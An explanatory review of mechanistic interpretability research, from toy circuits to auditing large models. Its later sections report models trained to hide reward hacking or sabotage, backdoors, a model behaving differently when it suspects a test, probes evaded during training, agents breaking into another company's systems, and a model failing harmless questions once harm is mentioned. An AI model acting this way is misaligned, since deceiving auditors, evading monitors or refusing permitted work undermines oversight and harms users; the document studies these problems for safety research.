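The team's tests supported this account. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network worse, while removing everything except those five improved it, lowering its loss by 70%. So the explanation left out mostly noise that hurt the network's performance, which is rare for explanations in this field.

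Knowing the algorithm also let them explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get new ones right. This network had memorised its examples after about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on new pairs until around pass 10,000. The team tested earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies and found that the circuit had grown steadily between those two points. The sudden improvement came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

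*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures of hidden progress most completely. People worried about dangerous abilities that appear without warning want similar measures for large models. But Nanda's team needed the finished circuit before it could look for traces of that circuit in earlier versions of the model, and the team could not predict when the jump would come.

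Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found that some networks solve the problem differently. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A transformer whose attention they had fixed, so that it didn't depend on the input, also put the numbers on circles but then used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

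The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 11 and 3 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 1. The numbers 8 and 6 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, and each other answer has its own line. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

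This weakness shows up in the formula for the score of an answer, which is the Clock's formula multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When the researchers isolated one circle of the altered network, this formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock's formula. The network compensates for the weak spots by using several circles. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

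Other networks used more complicated methods, and some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. This is a problem for the strong form of Olah's universality claim. If small changes in design can change the algorithm for adding two numbers, researchers can't assume that a circuit from one language model will reappear in the next. The weaker claim, that similar features recur, holds up better, because both methods put the numbers on circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that the methods share an algorithm at a more abstract level. To predict a particular network's mistakes, though, researchers would still have to find out which version it used.

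### Choosing between two names

Unlike a network trained only to add, a language model does many things. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

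The team worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along the route to a chosen later part of the model and leaves its other effects alone. In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads do a similar job by attending to the word after the first "John", with the help of heads that copy each token's identity to the next position. Both groups pass on where the repeated name first appeared.
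2. At the final "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (S is for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this information over. It steers later heads away from "John", mainly by its position in the sentence and to a lesser extent by the name itself.
3. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence. Because of the previous step, they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

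The team also found two heads that, unlike name-movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The last class is eight backup name-movers. The researchers expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name-movers, but the margin between the two names fell by only 5% because the backups took over.

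The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. The margin between the two names' scores averaged 3.56 in the full model. It fell to 3.10 when the team replaced the activity of all heads outside the circuit with averages, a faithfulness of 87%.

This figure doesn't show that the explanation is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two that work against the answer, came within 0.1 of the full model, so the less complete explanation scored better. The researchers therefore tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether performance fell equally in both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that produced the largest gap, the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect.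 They could not explain most of those combinations.

The researchers had also left all the neurons running. Ablating any single layer of neurons after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task with all the neurons ablated, and nobody had worked out what they contributed.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. The team inserted "Mary had a good day" before John gave away the drink, and the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. As a control, they added an extra mention of John instead, which had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

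The task has become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the mistakes of GPT-2 small, which named the right person in only 79.7% of the paper's prompts. A circuit that explains how a model usually gets a task right may not explain its mistakes.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same methods to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. Chinchilla is about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small, which critics could call a toy by 2022. The paper used multiple-choice exam questions, such as when Marx thought religion would disappear, with four answers labelled A to D. The model has to identify the right answer and also give its letter. The full model gave the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters was near chance.

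The team studied only the second half of the task, how the model gets from the right answer to its letter. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and layers of neurons, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the right letter. When the researchers copied the activations of those 45 from one question into another, the model usually gave the first question's right letter.

The most interesting of them were the "correct letter" heads. Earlier heads gather information from the text of the right answer and bring it to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use that information to attend to the matching letter, then copy the letter to the output. Each head chooses between the letters by comparing lists of 128 numbers. The team could reduce this comparison to three dimensions with no loss of performance, which suggested that the heads were using something simple.

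The team guessed that the heads represent "the Nth item in a list". If so, the simplified heads should still work with other labels. They held up when the team changed the punctuation or removed the introduction to the question, but recovered only a third to a half of the effect when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently combine a general idea of list position with something specific to the letters A to D, and the team could not predict how they would handle unusual labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

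Finding the important parts of a large model had turned out easier than many people expected. Working out what information passes between them was much harder, and an auditor would need to do that to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The study also left out the part of the task that requires knowledge, so it doesn't explain how Chinchilla finds the right answer to a question about what Marx thought.

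### How tests of circuits go wrong

In 2022, Redwood Research, the non-profit where Wang's team worked, proposed a stricter way to test explanations. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 pass on only the position of the repeated name, replacing their output with their output from a sentence about other people should make no difference, as long as the repeated name is in the same place. If the model does worse after all the swaps that the explanation allows, the explanation is incomplete.

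The method requires researchers to state their explanations precisely, and Redwood used it to refine its account of induction in a small language model. But a vague explanation allows few swaps, so it passes easily. Someone who claims that every detail matters allows no swaps and gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore still have to judge how specific an explanation is, as well as whether it passes.

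Backup heads cause a different problem. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) looked for them in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later one often increased its contribution. Some late layers of neurons normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring word, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

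Wang's team had guessed that backups arise because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which would favour having them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general cause, because their model was trained without random switching-off and still compensated for damage. They don't know why training would produce backups for damage that never occurs in normal use.

While backups can make an important part look unimportant, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can make an irrelevant one look important. Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer's activations, because features tend to correspond to directions. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how this can mislead. It has three hidden units and simply outputs its input:

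- The first unit holds a copy of the input, but nothing reads it.
- The second is always 0, though the output would include twice its value if it ever changed.
- The third holds a copy of the input and passes it to the output.

With an input of 3, the hidden units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. With an input of 7, they are (7, 0, 7). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction that adds the first two units together changes their sum from 3 to 7 and keeps their difference at 3, so the hidden units become (5, 2, 3). The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

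The patch works perfectly, and a researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input to the output. In fact neither of the two units does anything in normal use. The patch turned a difference in the unread unit into activity in the silent one, and so created a route that the network never uses. (In such a simple network one could redescribe the hidden units so that the misleading direction becomes the real one. The team argues that this would be far less natural in a transformer, where it would mean mixing separate parts of the model.)

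They found the same illusion in GPT-2 small. An automated search found a direction in one layer of neurons that seemed to carry the position of the names, and patching it cut the margin between the two names by 47%. But patching the whole layer had no such effect, and removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model reduced the cut to 13.5%. The same search in the residual stream found a direction that passed these checks, so the method can work. They think patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to this illusion.

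The illusion also helps to explain a puzzle about Meng's work on factual recall. Other researchers had found that they could edit a fact in a model by changing a layer that did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

Their warning applied to one of the most ambitious results of that year. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a search of this kind on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions. The task was to determine whether a price fell between two limits. They reported that Alpaca computes two true-or-false values, one for each limit, and combines them. This is a very clear account for a model that size. But a search that tries huge numbers of directions and keeps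 those that change the answer as intended could also find directions that the model doesn't use. That possibility doesn't refute the Alpaca result, but it means the result needs support from other kinds of evidence, which the two-names circuit already had when Makelov's team tested its own search there.

### Automating the search

Finding all these circuits took a lot of skilled work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the most tedious part with an algorithm called ACDC. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produces it and a matching set that doesn't. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each connection between two parts of the model, it replaces the activations passing through with activations from the other set of prompts. If the model's predictions change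 by less than a chosen threshold, it permanently deletes the connection.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits automatically, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for this behaviour by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. The earlier work had found all 68, and they included all five types of component in the circuit.

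ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended heavily on the choice of replacement prompts and on how the team measured success. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did poorly with its usual replacements and perfectly when the team used zeros instead, which researchers normally try to avoid. Even for the dates, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuit can change substantially depending on whether the comparison prompt's year ends in 00 or 01. People also still have to work out what the connections do after ACDC has found them.

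Faster methods followed, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a short history of them. The main one, attribution patching, estimates the effect of many patches at once using the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. It sometimes finds better circuits than ACDC does.

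*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* ran statistical tests on six published circuits to check whether each one preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is concentrated in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. In two of the circuits, researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. A published circuit is therefore best seen as an approximation, and a different team might well include different parts of the model.

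### Where circuit-finding stands

In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached one answer. They made it possible to describe the steps of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in terms of concepts instead of attention heads. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's layers of neurons with a large set of features. They then run a prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from that run, so that each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and "error" terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The graph shows these contributions. The researchers delete the small ones, group similar features by hand and test the result by intervening in the original model.

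In one example, the prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step rather than just recalling a memorised pairing of Dallas and Austin.

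Anthropic said that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A quarter is impressive for a model of this kind but far too low for an audit, because someone checking a model for deception can't look only at the prompts where the method works. The original graphs also didn't explain attention. For the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph could show the model copying "Mary" but not why its heads attended to Mary, which is most of what Wang's team had explained.

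OpenAI tried making the model simpler instead. In November 2025 it described small language models trained with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. To close quoted text in computer code, the model has to produce the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head then copies that information to the end of the text. These few connections were enough to do the task on their own, and the model failed without them. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

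This avoids much of the guesswork, because developers train the network to have few connections to explain. But OpenAI estimates that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. They may be more useful for studying how circuits work in general, if ordinary models turn out to use similar circuits.

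Much of the work in 2026 addresses problems already visible in 2023. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a way of finding circuits that accounts for interactions between parts of a model, which cause the trouble with backup heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines whether circuits that look different on different inputs really work differently. In one check, on repeated text in five models, the connections that two circuits shared differed only slightly in where along the text they had their effect. If that holds more widely, some of the disagreement between published circuits comes from the search for circuits rather than from the model.

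*DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Each graph explains one feature at one place in the image and one step of the process, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.

Numbers like these are the reason for automating the remaining manual work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features in a graph using their descriptions, which people had done by hand. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as people's. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. The team then had it label 1,000 graphs for ordinary Wikipedia text, and a second model picked out the ones that looked worth a person's time. This removes a serious bottleneck.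 However, the 97% comes from questions where the researchers already knew which step to look for, and for the Wikipedia text the team had no right answers to check the labels against. Labelling a graph also can't recover a step missing from it.

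## Has the understanding been of practical use?

An engineer or safety auditor could use interpretability to find unknown faults in a model, explain known ones, or show that the model has no serious faults. At the end of 2023 there was little evidence for any of these uses. Three years later, the evidence is strongest for explaining known faults. Interpretability tools sometimes find hidden faults that simpler methods miss, though simpler methods have done better in the broadest comparison so far. Nobody has yet used interpretability to show that a model is safe.

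### Editing facts

By the end of 2023 the best-known application was changing a fact inside a model. Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for this in 2022, called ROME (rank-one model editing). It builds on their hypothesis that neurons in the middle layers recall such facts. They treated one layer's output weights, W, as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower" are the key, k, and what the layer then adds to the residual stream is the value, Wk. To move the tower to Rome, they did the following:

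1. They ran the model on several texts that mention the Eiffel Tower and averaged the keys to get k\*.
2. They searched for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer adds it to the residual stream.
3. They replaced W with W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ.

Here u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk\* = 1, while uᵀk is as small as possible for the keys that come up in ordinary text. For the Eiffel Tower, the new weights give Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) × 1, which is v\*. If another landmark's key k gives uᵀk = 0.02, its value shifts by only 2% of v\* − Wk\*. The edited model also placed the tower in Rome in sentences with different wording, and its output about other landmarks mostly stayed the same.

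Changing a fact by editing one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there, because editing another layer might have worked just as well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, points out that many studies had used successful edits to check their claims about where facts are stored. Hase's team measured how strongly patching pointed to each layer for a given fact, and then edited the fact at different layers. They could change facts by editing layers where patching suggested the fact was not stored, and the patching results were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit.

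One possible reason is that an edit can open a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov's team had shown. Another is that models recall a fact through several paths at once, as Shone and Dunlap found in 2026, so there may be no single place to look. Either way, an engineer could have chosen which layer to edit by trying each one on a sample of facts. ROME worked, but the claim about where facts are stored contributed little to its success.

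### Faults planted in an image network

Casper and colleagues built a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) to test whether interpretability tools help people discover faults. They planted 12 triggers in an image-recognition network. For example, a small sticker on any photograph made the network give a particular wrong label. Sixteen saliency methods often failed to reveal the trigger even on photographs that contained it, where they only had to highlight the right spot. Seven methods that generate images to activate the network had mixed results.

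None of these methods traces circuits, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about mechanistic interpretability. The closest circuit researchers came to such a success was solving Casper's own puzzle, which involved a tiny network.

### The case for and against simple baselines

Sceptics count a tool as useful only if it beats the simplest method that could do the same job. In 2023 supporters could reply that the science was too young to judge this way, since sparse autoencoders for language models were only a few months old.

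Some still object to the test. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and then have to compete with methods that skip it, so the research that survives is whatever competes successfully, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a reasonable defence of doing the research, but it doesn't show that the research is already useful.

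Sam Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, accepts that if interpretability is ever going to help, vague and approximate versions should help already. But he thinks researchers have picked the wrong tasks. He expects most of the value to come from cases where nobody has data that isolates what they want to detect. Suppose a model might be telling people either what is true or what they already believe. Wherever people know the right answer, the two are the same, so no example that people can label can distinguish them. A classifier trained on such examples could learn either one. Someone who could see which concept the model was using might be able to choose between them.

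One commenter doubted that this would come up much in practice, since people could put the same effort into creating better data. Marks's own best example has also become weaker. His team had used sparse autoencoder features, and no gender labels, to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks says this makes him less confident that the technique will work on harder cases, but he doesn't say the argument for it is wrong.

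### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

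Their simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means "harmful". They compared it with a probe that could use only one or a few sparse autoencoder features. The team expected this second probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

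The linear probe generalised better to new prompts than the autoencoder features did. The measure was how often a detector gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The probe did this every time on the training data and about 99.9% of the time on the new prompts. No single feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

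The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. It scored less than 0.001 lower than a probe on the real activations on the training prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new ones. So the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases, which is where a safety monitor most needs it.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by learning punctuation. Fixing this flaw helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

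Even this advantage may not be unique to sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, but they report in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Kantamneni and Engels point to three earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders had helped with a practical task, but each examined a single example, and not all of them compared it rigorously with alternatives. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines also beat sparse autoencoders at steering.

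A commenter on the DeepMind results thought the test was unfair because "harmful intent" is a human concept, and the model may use a slightly different one. A probe trained on human labels will find the human concept, while a sparse autoencoder might correctly find the model's own and score worse for it. The commenter suggested testing which method better predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a better test of understanding. But a company that wants to block harmful requests needs the human concept, and the probe was clearly better for that job.

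Researchers also disagree about whether the success of probes counts as a success for interpretability. Nanda counts probes among the field's useful tools. Marks says that someone who uses a probe only to classify, without using the direction it finds, isn't doing interpretability. On his view, the DeepMind result should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not just of sparse autoencoders.

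Probes need labelled examples, which people don't always have. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could serve the same purpose without any further training. A Claude agent or a similarity search picked neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. An auditor can therefore use them when a new concern comes up, before anyone has collected data on it.

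Companies are also building probes to detect specific kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to score well on a task, and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an outside test would be welcome.

A method that detects a behaviour can't necessarily switch it off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*) tried to disable backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. They steered the models along a direction taken from an Anthropic probe for detecting backdoored models, which worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

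### Auditing models with hidden faults

A probe tests for something its designers already had in mind. Auditors also want to find problems they haven't thought of, and the best way to test whether they can is to hide a problem in a model and see who finds it.

The exercise Amodei cited was an auditing game of this kind, which Marks and others at Anthropic ran in early 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Synthetic documents described 52 supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to give answers that the reward models would score highly and to hide that it was doing so.

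Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the problem was. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find it.

This shows that access matters, but it doesn't show that interpretability does, because the successful teams could also read the documents that had caused the problem. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He took this as evidence that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

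Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the set-up with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After they trained the model to resist questioning, methods that used only its outputs failed. One method from the original game was to give a model the start of a third-person description of an assistant's odd behaviour and let it complete the text. This revealed something relevant in 11.4% of attempts on Anthropic's model, but almost never worked on the Llama model.

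They then found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active whenever the model exploited one of the flaws, whether it was recommending films, telling people to vote or adding needless decimal places. This is an impressive link between behaviours that look unrelated. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they weren't sure that finding the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know about the flaws.

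Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got the strongest result for interpretability on this problem by having AI auditing agents investigate the original model with a natural language autoencoder. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with baseline tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. This removes the main objection to the 2025 game, though the result covers only one model.

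A much broader comparison was less favourable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could submit up to ten guesses. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. Those tools used another AI model to write a wide range of prompts and collected the answers, without looking inside the model under investigation.

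Interpretability tools had mixed results and mostly helped with easier targets, though there were some striking exceptions. Some models had been trained to argue subtly against AI regulation. An agent investigating one group of these models never found the behaviour through conversation, but it succeeded 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sparse autoencoders also helped in a similar case. The agent received a list of the features most active on 50 unremarkable prompts, noticed several about AI governance, and then asked the model about regulation.

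Some of the shortfall may be due to the agent. Tools that produced good evidence often failed to improve its results, because it tried them a few times and went back to conversation, or couldn't tell which features were useful. Better agents might get more out of the same tools, though they might also get more out of conversation.

Shone and Dunlap report another promising approach, comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but it requires an earlier version of the model that doesn't have them.

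### Explaining faults that have already appeared

Investigators who already know about a fault have an easier job because they know which conversations to examine and can check an explanation by acting on it.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to describe the model's activations in these conversations. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the team changed the word to champagne. The descriptions led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

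This is the kind of result an engineer would hope for, because it identified a cause that people could check and fix. The case doesn't prove that the tool was necessary, since an experienced engineer might have searched the training data for mismatched languages anyway. The tool's descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The team found that the general theme was usually right, and treated the descriptions as leads to confirm by other means.

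Researchers at Anthropic gave a more mechanical explanation of another fault in November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, it got only 62 right (48.1%). They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to stop attention heads from attending to the right answer. Turning down that one feature brought the score back up to 120 (93%). They presented this as preliminary, but the repair is good evidence for the explanation.

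A study of "unlearning" shows that finding a problem and explaining it can require different tools. Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems, and usually check the result with multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to the full text of each answer, rather than asking them to pick a letter. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

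That discovery needed only the model's output probabilities, but examining the neurons helped explain it. In some models, cybersecurity text acted like a trigger that scrambled the internal computation. In two of these cases, removing a single direction from the activations raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In other models, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and was suppressed near the end. For several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the answers. Developers can use this distinction because a fix for scrambled computation would not stop suppression near the output.

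Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic has put significant resources into investigating serious incidents, including one in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Other investigators have had less to work with. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's report nor the outside assessors' report mentions interpretability, and that the assessors relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

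### Showing that a model is safe

The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the DeepMind team's favourite example, shows that interpretability can help here but is far from enough. According to Henry, the model's original score of zero came from 100 scenarios. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a score of zero would normally suggest a true rate below about 3%. But this assumes the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and it had said it suspected a test in more than 80% of the scenarios.

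When Anthropic steered the model away from suspecting a test, most settings gave rates of 0–5%, and the rate of about 8% was near the top of the range. Steering along random directions did not have this effect. Even the worst result was no higher than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Interpretability therefore showed that the rate of zero was unreliable, but it did not provide an equally reassuring result.

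Companies still rely heavily on how a model behaves when they judge whether it is safe to release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs. The agent's summary and scores had identified only one of the three.

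The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The auditor was also less certain about the harmless models. He gave each a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur, and in a real audit he would have followed up several warning signs.

Showing that a model has no hidden fault is harder than finding one, because a clean result is only as reliable as the audit's ability to find faults. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault, and that an audit finds half of these faults and never raises a false alarm (the numbers are invented, though half is close to the best average in AuditBench). Out of 100 models, the audit catches five and passes 95, of which five are faulty. A clean audit reduces the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 5%. AuditBench can't measure how often its tools would wrongly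 flag a harmless model, because all 56 of its models have something hidden in them.

A real model might also learn to evade the tools. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Nanda answers that interpretability can be one of several layers of defence, and that it adds something even if it misses a lot, as long as it doesn't miss the same things as the other layers. To measure how far that holds, researchers would need to run activation monitors and behavioural tests on the same hidden faults, including faults in models that try to evade both.

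## Does competition between labs speed up or slow down interpretability?

AI companies fund much of the world's interpretability research while competing to build the most powerful models. Rivalry might bring money and talented people into the field, but it might also lead companies to duplicate each other's work and hide their failures. There have been examples of both since 2023. The field benefited most clearly when rivals published enough for others to build on. The clearest failure was at OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety researchers a large amount of computing power and, according to people who knew the team's work, never provided it.

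### Who was competing by the end of 2023

The field was very small. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. That team had hired ten people during 2023, so it probably more than doubled that year.

OpenAI had announced the largest commitment of resources. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set out its plan to learn, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it to solve the rest of the problem. At the checking stage, OpenAI wanted to use interpretability to automate the search for "problematic internals". It had tried a version of this two months earlier, when it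 used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

Jan Leike led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said it had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. Only some of them worked on interpretability. Leike thought the 20% was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and plausibly larger than all the others combined.

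Google DeepMind's figures also cover more than interpretability. An August 2024 reply to readers of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* put the company's safety teams at 30 to 50 people, depending on whom one counts. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which implies roughly 22 to 36 people at the end of 2023. Neel Nanda was one of the new arrivals. He had worked with Olah at Anthropic and then independently before joining DeepMind's team for language models, according to Filan (2023), who interviewed him that February. DeepMind could also study large private models, such as Chinchilla, that outsiders could not.

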